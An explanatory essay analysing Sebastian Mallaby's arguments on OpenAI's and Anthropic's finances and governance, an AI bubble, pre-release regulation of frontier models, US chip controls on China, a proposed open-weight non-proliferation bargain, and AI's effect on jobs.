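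OpenAI's growth then stalled, partly because its newest model, GPT-6.2, was poorly received. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, which Forlini reports was roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target.

Investors have also become harder to persuade. In September OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. It lowered its target to $20 billion and has struggled to raise even that, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). By early November it had secured the first $11 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had postponed its stock market listing until 2027 (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic, however, raised $81 billion when it listed in November.

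Mallaby was also broadly right that it's hard to make money from consumers. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI began showing advertisements in February and said in August that they were on track to bring in $1 billion a year. That is about 2% of its annualised revenue. Businesses now supply more than half of OpenAI's income, which is a large part of why the company has lasted better than he expected.

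### Who can tell a founder to stop?

Mallaby thinks OpenAI overspent because nobody had the power to stop its leaders. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that American capitalism has several good ways of disciplining managers. If a public company does badly, its share price falls and an activist hedge fund demands changes. A private equity firm buys the whole company, so managers answer to a single owner. An early venture capitalist buys about a quarter of a start-up, and its founder needs to keep that investor happy to raise more money.

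Growth investors, who buy in once a company is worth about a billion dollars, have been important for only about fifteen years. Mallaby complains that they treat the founder as a genius. They ask for no seat on the board, take the founder's side in any dispute and let founders hold super-voting shares with ten votes each. His example of what can go wrong is Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which cost an enormous amount to run while its users paid nothing and posted the results on social media. He thinks any sensible board would have objected.

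LexBlog offers some support for this, blaming the collapses of WeWork, Theranos and FTX mostly on dominant founders whom investors failed to monitor. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) takes the opposite view in *Late Stage Venture Is About Late Stage Founders*, arguing that an investor's job is to find the rare founders who keep making good decisions and give them freedom. It has an interest in saying so, since founders choose whose money to take. But if a company does badly, investors in the next round can take back some of that freedom by insisting on more ordinary terms, according to Fortune's *The new extreme in founder friendly deals* (2025).

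OpenAI is a poor example of Mallaby's theory because its staff, rather than any super-voting shares, defeated the directors who sacked Altman.

Anthropic is an even more awkward case. In June, Mallaby said it would be fine because it was well managed and about to go public. It filed to go public in October. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the seven co-founders own a single special share through a holding company. The share gives them no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Anthropic warns in the filing that public shareholders generally can't affect the outcome, "regardless of how they vote".

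Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The founders therefore got their special share by taking the company public, though Mallaby trusts the stock market to discipline managers. An activist hedge fund could buy every share on sale to the public and still lose the vote.

The founders don't have complete control, though. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, elects a majority of the board. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes follow the public's. The trust is fairly close to the independent oversight that Hassabis wanted from Google. But it has no financial stake in the company, so its trustees have less reason than shareholders to worry about waste.

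Founder control isn't necessarily bad for shareholders. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. The gap may arise because investors accept worse terms from companies that already look strong. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) describes the research on the value of these shares as inconclusive.

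Anthropic's results so far support Mallaby's confidence in its managers. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter on revenue of $17 billion, and in early December its shares were 45% above their listing price. But it has committed to $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). That is about six times its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. If its managers have misjudged demand, public shareholders can sell their shares but can't vote the founders out.

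### How a crash would spread

Mallaby thinks a crash could start with ordinary companies trying to save money. Many let their staff use AI as much as they liked and ran up large bills. Some now send simple questions to a cheap model and keep the expensive one for hard questions. If enough companies do this, demand for data centres and chips could fall.

He expects the damage to reach everyone else in two ways. Falling share prices would shrink people's retirement savings, so they would spend less. Technology companies would also spend less on building data centres, and he told the Council on Foreign Relations that this spending accounts for at least half of American economic growth.

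That may be too high, because American data centres rely heavily on chips made abroad. When an American company spends a billion dollars on chips from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by a billion dollars, so the purchase adds nothing to American output. Mallaby doesn't say whether he has subtracted imports. If he hasn't, his figure overstates how much the spending adds to American growth, and foreign suppliers would bear part of the loss if construction stopped.

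Mallaby also worries that the Federal Reserve would have less room to help in a crash, because inflation has been above its target for five years. He says the Fed should have raised interest rates more, partly because a bubble "was inflating on its watch". This suggests that by June he was worried about more than OpenAI.

OpenAI's troubles are hard to separate from those of other companies. On 4 December, news of its flat revenue helped push Nvidia's shares down 8% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, down 12%, although the appearance of Nvidia's chief executive before a Senate committee also hurt Nvidia's shares. Nvidia invests in OpenAI as well as supplying chips to AI companies. INET's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* compares such circular deals to those of the late 1990s, when suppliers and their customers propped up one another's share prices.

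Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* goes further than Mallaby and predicts that the whole AI boom will almost certainly end in a crash, but it argues that bubbles can leave real benefits behind. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft or Amazon could still use the data centres built for it, but they would have to do so quickly, because chips go out of date much faster than the railways and fibre-optic cables built during earlier bubbles.

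## What does Mallaby want governments to do about AI?

Mallaby thinks governments have to impose the restraint that competing labs can't impose on themselves. In a September Chatham House interview, *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), he argued that regulation was urgent. But he thinks governments want other things from AI besides safety, and this makes the politics hard.

In a 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs, Mallaby and the computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum call the problem an AI trilemma. American policymakers want national security, which for most of them means staying ahead of China; economic security, which depends on companies continuing to innovate; and societal security, which means looking after a public that is anxious about AI.

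Pursuing any two of these goals could damage the third. If a government cares only about China and growth, it will let labs build as fast as they can, and workers and the neighbours of data centres will have to put up with the results. If it wants growth and a contented public, it may make cheap AI available to everyone, including people who will misuse it. If it puts security and the public first, it will test and restrict new models, and companies will innovate more slowly.

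Mallaby's claim is looser than what economists usually mean by a "trilemma", which is a case where a country can have any two things but never all three. For example, a country can't fix its exchange rate, let money cross its borders freely and set its own interest rates all at once. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that the goals conflict "in certain respects". He thinks piecemeal fixes will fail and wants governments to work on all three goals together, which only makes sense if a government can have a fair amount of each.

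### The "singularity delusion"

Many people in American labs think the country that reaches AGI first will win, because once a model can write a better model, which writes a better one still, progress becomes so fast that nobody else can catch up. The head of one major lab told Mallaby a few years ago that the United States only had to slow China down for three or four years, because by then the race would be over.

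Mallaby and Elbaum call this the singularity delusion. Mallaby accepts that AI already writes much of the code for new AI, but he thinks using AI elsewhere will take a long time. A law firm, for example, has to get its clients' permission to use AI on their data, protect the data from hackers and settle who is liable for mistakes. Somebody also has to build the data centres and power stations.

He suspects that China is better at this part. On a visit in March he heard about cameras that inspect the Shanghai–Beijing bullet trains, so mechanics no longer have to crawl underneath, and about sensors that let a downstream city pay an upstream city for cleaner water. These examples may not be typical, since companies tend to show visitors what works.

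Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think changes in people and organisations will determine how fast it affects the world. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published much more dramatic evidence the same month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete 50% of the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and METR finds that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months.

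Mallaby could accept all of this, since a model may be able to do a job that a hospital or a bank won't let it do. But his argument is weaker where the stakes are highest. A lab doesn't need a client's permission to use its own model for AI research, the step that the singularity theory depends on, and criminals don't need a bank's approval to use a model to rob it. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that half of all office jobs will vanish in a few years, but it doesn't make it safe to ignore who has the best model.

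### A regulator that can say no

Mallaby wants a federal authority to examine every frontier model before its release, as the United States already does with aircraft and medicines. Its staff would attack the model to see whether it would help someone build a bioweapon or flood a city by tampering with a dam. The company couldn't release a model that did. He calls this "perfectly simple". He rejects the objection that software is too slippery to regulate, because companies train frontier models on enormous clusters of chips, which are easy to find.

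He thinks politicians have lacked the will to do it. The Biden administration settled for voluntary commitments, even though Ben Buchanan, who worked on AI policy in the White House, met little resistance from the labs. The Trump administration then wanted to speed up AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was alarmingly good at hacking, and the government had to improvise. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) describes a remarkable shift among Trump officials who had spent months dismissing such risks. At one point the government told Anthropic not to supply Mythos to foreigners, and Anthropic cut off everyone. Mallaby complains that OpenAI had a fairly similar model and got no such order.

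Drug regulation is less simple than he suggests, because a regulator can have a legal veto and still depend on the company for nearly everything it knows. The Food and Drug Administration mostly doesn't test drugs itself, but reviews the results of trials that companies run. The Federal Aviation Administration likewise let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months and killed 346 people.

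*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that come close to Mallaby's idea. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Bill | Who would test the models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
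| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No advanced model could come out without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is closest to what Mallaby describes, because the government would do the testing. The MONITOR Act is closer to how drug approval really works. Hashim and his co-writers say the MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law, so Mallaby already has some of what he wanted without a new statute.

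Mallaby talks about testing models before release, but he tends to leave out the danger that a lab can use a dangerous model internally for months without releasing it. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would also test models before internal use, and the government could limit how fast a company's models improve. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports and many other groups had asked the Senate for testing before both internal use and release, with standards set by the government rather than the companies (ARI 2026).

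None of the bills is law. The SAFE AI Act began as a bipartisan outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), but it has only one Republican backer. The FRONTIER Act had a Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, when it appeared in July (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), but he hasn't formally joined the revised version. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Hashim considers much weaker than the FRONTIER Act (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). He thinks it might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

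Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force. On METR's trend, the length of tasks that models can do could double five times in that period, to 32 times what it is now.

A stronger regulator also gives more power to whoever runs the government. The law professor Jack Goldsmith raised this worry with Mallaby in a podcast interview, *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, and Mallaby agreed that AI could centralise power in a disturbing way. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that officials may punish a company for its opinions. Published safety standards would make it harder for them to disguise a punishment as a safety decision.

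### How Mallaby changed his mind about chips

An American regulator can't stop a Chinese lab, so the Biden administration tried to deprive China of computing power by restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Mallaby supported the policy in a long Washington Post essay in January 2023 because he thought it might keep China from building frontier AI at all.

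He began to have doubts in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an impressive model despite the controls, and his March trip added to them. In April he wrote in The New York Times that the controls had failed. Chinese companies had rented data centres abroad, stacked older chips together and quickly copied American advances, according to Newser's *Op-Ed* (2026), and their models were only months behind.

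He also came home with a different view of Chinese attitudes to AI safety. Friends from the Biden administration had told him that China didn't care about it, because the country's worst memories, such as the Cultural Revolution, were of political disasters, while technology had helped to make it rich. But the people he met kept bringing up safety before he did. Mallaby told The Wire China that he was there for eight days and had perhaps thirty conversations, so he doesn't claim to have surveyed the country. His translator warned him that the Communist Party wanted to do little except accelerate. The people he met were also the audience for a book about a scientist who fears his own invention, so they were probably more interested in safety than most.

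Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls at Biden's National Security Council and is now Mallaby's colleague, debated him in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. McGuire doesn't think DeepSeek proved much, because in 2025 a company could still build a good model with relatively few chips. He expects the shortage to hurt China more each year as frontier models need more chips.

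McGuire estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce about 4% as much AI computing power this year as Nvidia. Huawei's best chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's best, and on Huawei's own plans it will be 17 times worse in two years. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough computing power to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. He adds that Chinese AI companies all say they are short of computing power.

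Mallaby replied that a lead of three to six months matters less than how quickly a country puts AI to use. McGuire partly agreed, but said that nobody could overcome a lead of 18 to 24 months by adopting AI faster. A possible reason is that, on METR's trend, a country six months behind would have models that handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's models can, while a country 24 months behind would have models that handle tasks about a hundredth as long.

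Both men agree that the controls have gaps. McGuire admits that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on an American company's cloud. In December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. He said he hadn't known about it. The smuggling supports Mallaby's doubts about enforcement, but it also suggests that China can't easily make such chips itself.

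McGuire's argument is stronger here. China's having good AI doesn't show that the controls failed, because its AI might have been better without them. Goldsmith made a similar point, saying he had always understood the aim as slowing China, and Mallaby conceded it. Mallaby even allowed that six months might be enough time to protect American computers from a new hacking model. By May he was telling The Wire China that he wouldn't give up the controls unilaterally, but would consider trading them for something more valuable.

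### What the bomb can teach

In exchange, he wants an agreement to keep dangerous AI from spreading. He argues that nuclear weapons posed two separate problems. The superpowers might fight each other, which they avoided because each could destroy the other, and terrorists or smaller states might get the bomb. To address the second problem, governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose statute they agreed in 1956, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries could have civilian nuclear power if they let inspectors in and didn't build weapons.

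On the first problem, Mallaby concludes that a somewhat stronger China might make the world more stable, because the only country ever to use atomic bombs did so when nobody else had them. One war is weak evidence for this. The Cuban Missile Crisis came after the American monopoly ended, and deterrence works better against missiles than against cyberattacks, because the victim of a cyberattack may not know who launched it. McGuire thinks that managing AI jointly with China would be far riskier than staying well ahead.

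Mallaby is more persuasive about the second problem. Chinese labs publish many of their best systems as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Users can remove the safeguards, and the maker can't switch the model off. When hackers used Claude and ChatGPT in an attack in Mexico, Anthropic and OpenAI cut off their access, which nobody could have done with a downloaded model. American companies, including Google, publish open-weight models too, and Mallaby told Goldsmith that these are dangerous by Hassabis's own analysis.

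In outline, his bargain would have both China and the United States stop releasing powerful open-weight models. Both governments would check models before release and keep track of large clusters of chips. In return, the United States might loosen its chip controls. Other countries would get access to good models that they could adapt to their own languages and cultures, provided they accepted the same rules. Mallaby thinks they would have little choice, because only China has any hope of building AI without American technology.

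Mallaby would also let a country have its own kill switch for AI models if it had a responsible AI safety institute to operate it. This is a clever inducement, because a European company that relies on American AI has to worry that someone in the White House will cut it off. But a local switch would only let a country turn a model off. The country would still need a guarantee that Washington wouldn't turn the model off first.

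### Where the comparison breaks down

Goldsmith doubts that the nuclear treaty is much of a guide. Inspectors know what a nuclear weapon looks like, but the same AI model can find security flaws for an engineer to fix or a thief to exploit. Governments would have to inspect private companies and enforce the rules against people who never signed up, and do both very quickly. Mallaby replies that giving up would be defeatist and that an imperfect agreement would be better than none.

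Mallaby's plan to monitor the clusters is a partial answer, because training a frontier model still takes a huge number of chips. But McGuire points out that better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for any given ability, so a small model on a personal computer might eventually have dangerous abilities. A thief could also copy a closed model, and inspectors can't count copies the way they count kilograms of uranium.

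Time is the hardest problem. Twelve years passed between the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and McGuire notes that China didn't join the treaty until 1992. Mallaby said in June that China was about eight months behind, perhaps as many as 15. On that estimate, counting from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, China would have its own version between December 2026 and July 2027.

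He hopes China will restrict such a model for its own reasons. One Chinese chief executive told him he wasn't sure how much longer his company could keep its models open. But Mallaby sees that China might restrict a hacking model at home and let people download it abroad, where it would mostly cause trouble for others.

The United States and China have at least started talking about AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*, while China said in its account that AI should always stay under human control. Voice of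 America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but that the agreement didn't appear in any written statement.

Mallaby was right that China would talk. But the promises so far mostly concern the danger of a superpower war, and he thinks the spread of open-weight models is more urgent. The talks also began while the chip controls were still in force, which suggests that Washington didn't need to give them up to get a meeting, though it may still have to offer something to get a deal. McGuire's own example is encouraging, because during the Cold War the Americans quietly cooperated with Moscow on the codes that stop a thief from arming a stolen nuclear weapon, even while competing on almost everything else.

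### Advice for Europe

Mallaby advises European leaders not to try to build every part of an AI industry themselves, since even the United States can't. He wants them to strengthen the choke points they already have, the parts of the supply chain that others can't easily replace. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Britain's Arm designs chips used in 99% of smartphones. Europe could use these choke points to bargain for a reliable supply of AI models.

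Later in the same interview he undermines this advice. He says ASML didn't want to join the controls on China but gave in because it depends heavily on the American market. He also finds it plausible that the United States might one day ration Europe's access to AI and demand a controlling stake in ASML. Choke points may get Europe better terms, but they won't protect it against a determined US government.

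Britain has tried persuasion instead. Hassabis privately suggested the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Chinese delegates attended. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) wants Britain to use its G20 presidency for similar persuasion, but he too thinks it needs the support of the United States and China.

### Jobs

Mallaby expects AI to eliminate fewer jobs than many people in the industry predict. He thinks Dario Amodei's claim this year that AI would disrupt half of entry-level jobs within five years is exaggerated. When Mallaby asked Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs and Natasha Sarin of Yale what the American unemployment rate would be in three years, both said about 4.5%.

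He still thinks governments should act now, because a small economic shock can have large political effects. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, about two million Americans lost their jobs to Chinese imports over 12 years. American employers lay off roughly that many people in an ordinary month. But the jobs lost to imports were gone permanently, and some manufacturing towns were hit very hard. Mallaby believes these losses helped turn the country against free trade and elect Trump.

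AI may not hit particular towns in the same way, but people are already angry, before most of the job losses have happened. At this year's commencement ceremonies, graduates booed speakers who praised AI. Voters also hate data centres. Mallaby thinks they mostly have no good reason to, since companies such as Alphabet offer to pay for local services and extra electricity. Hashim and his co-writers cite a Transformer poll in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown.

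Mallaby would give young Americans accounts containing shares in leading AI companies, so that they gain if the companies do well. He also favours wage insurance. If someone loses a job that paid $70,000 and finds another at $50,000, the government might pay half the difference for a few years. Finally, he would tax labour less and capital more, so that companies have less reason to replace people with machines.

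Wage insurance would help a laid-off programmer who finds worse-paid work, but it does nothing for a graduate who can't find a first job, and graduates were the ones booing. Mallaby says these policies have no downside, but by the logic of his own trilemma they must have one, because a tax on capital would also fall on the chips and data centres he wants American companies to keep building.
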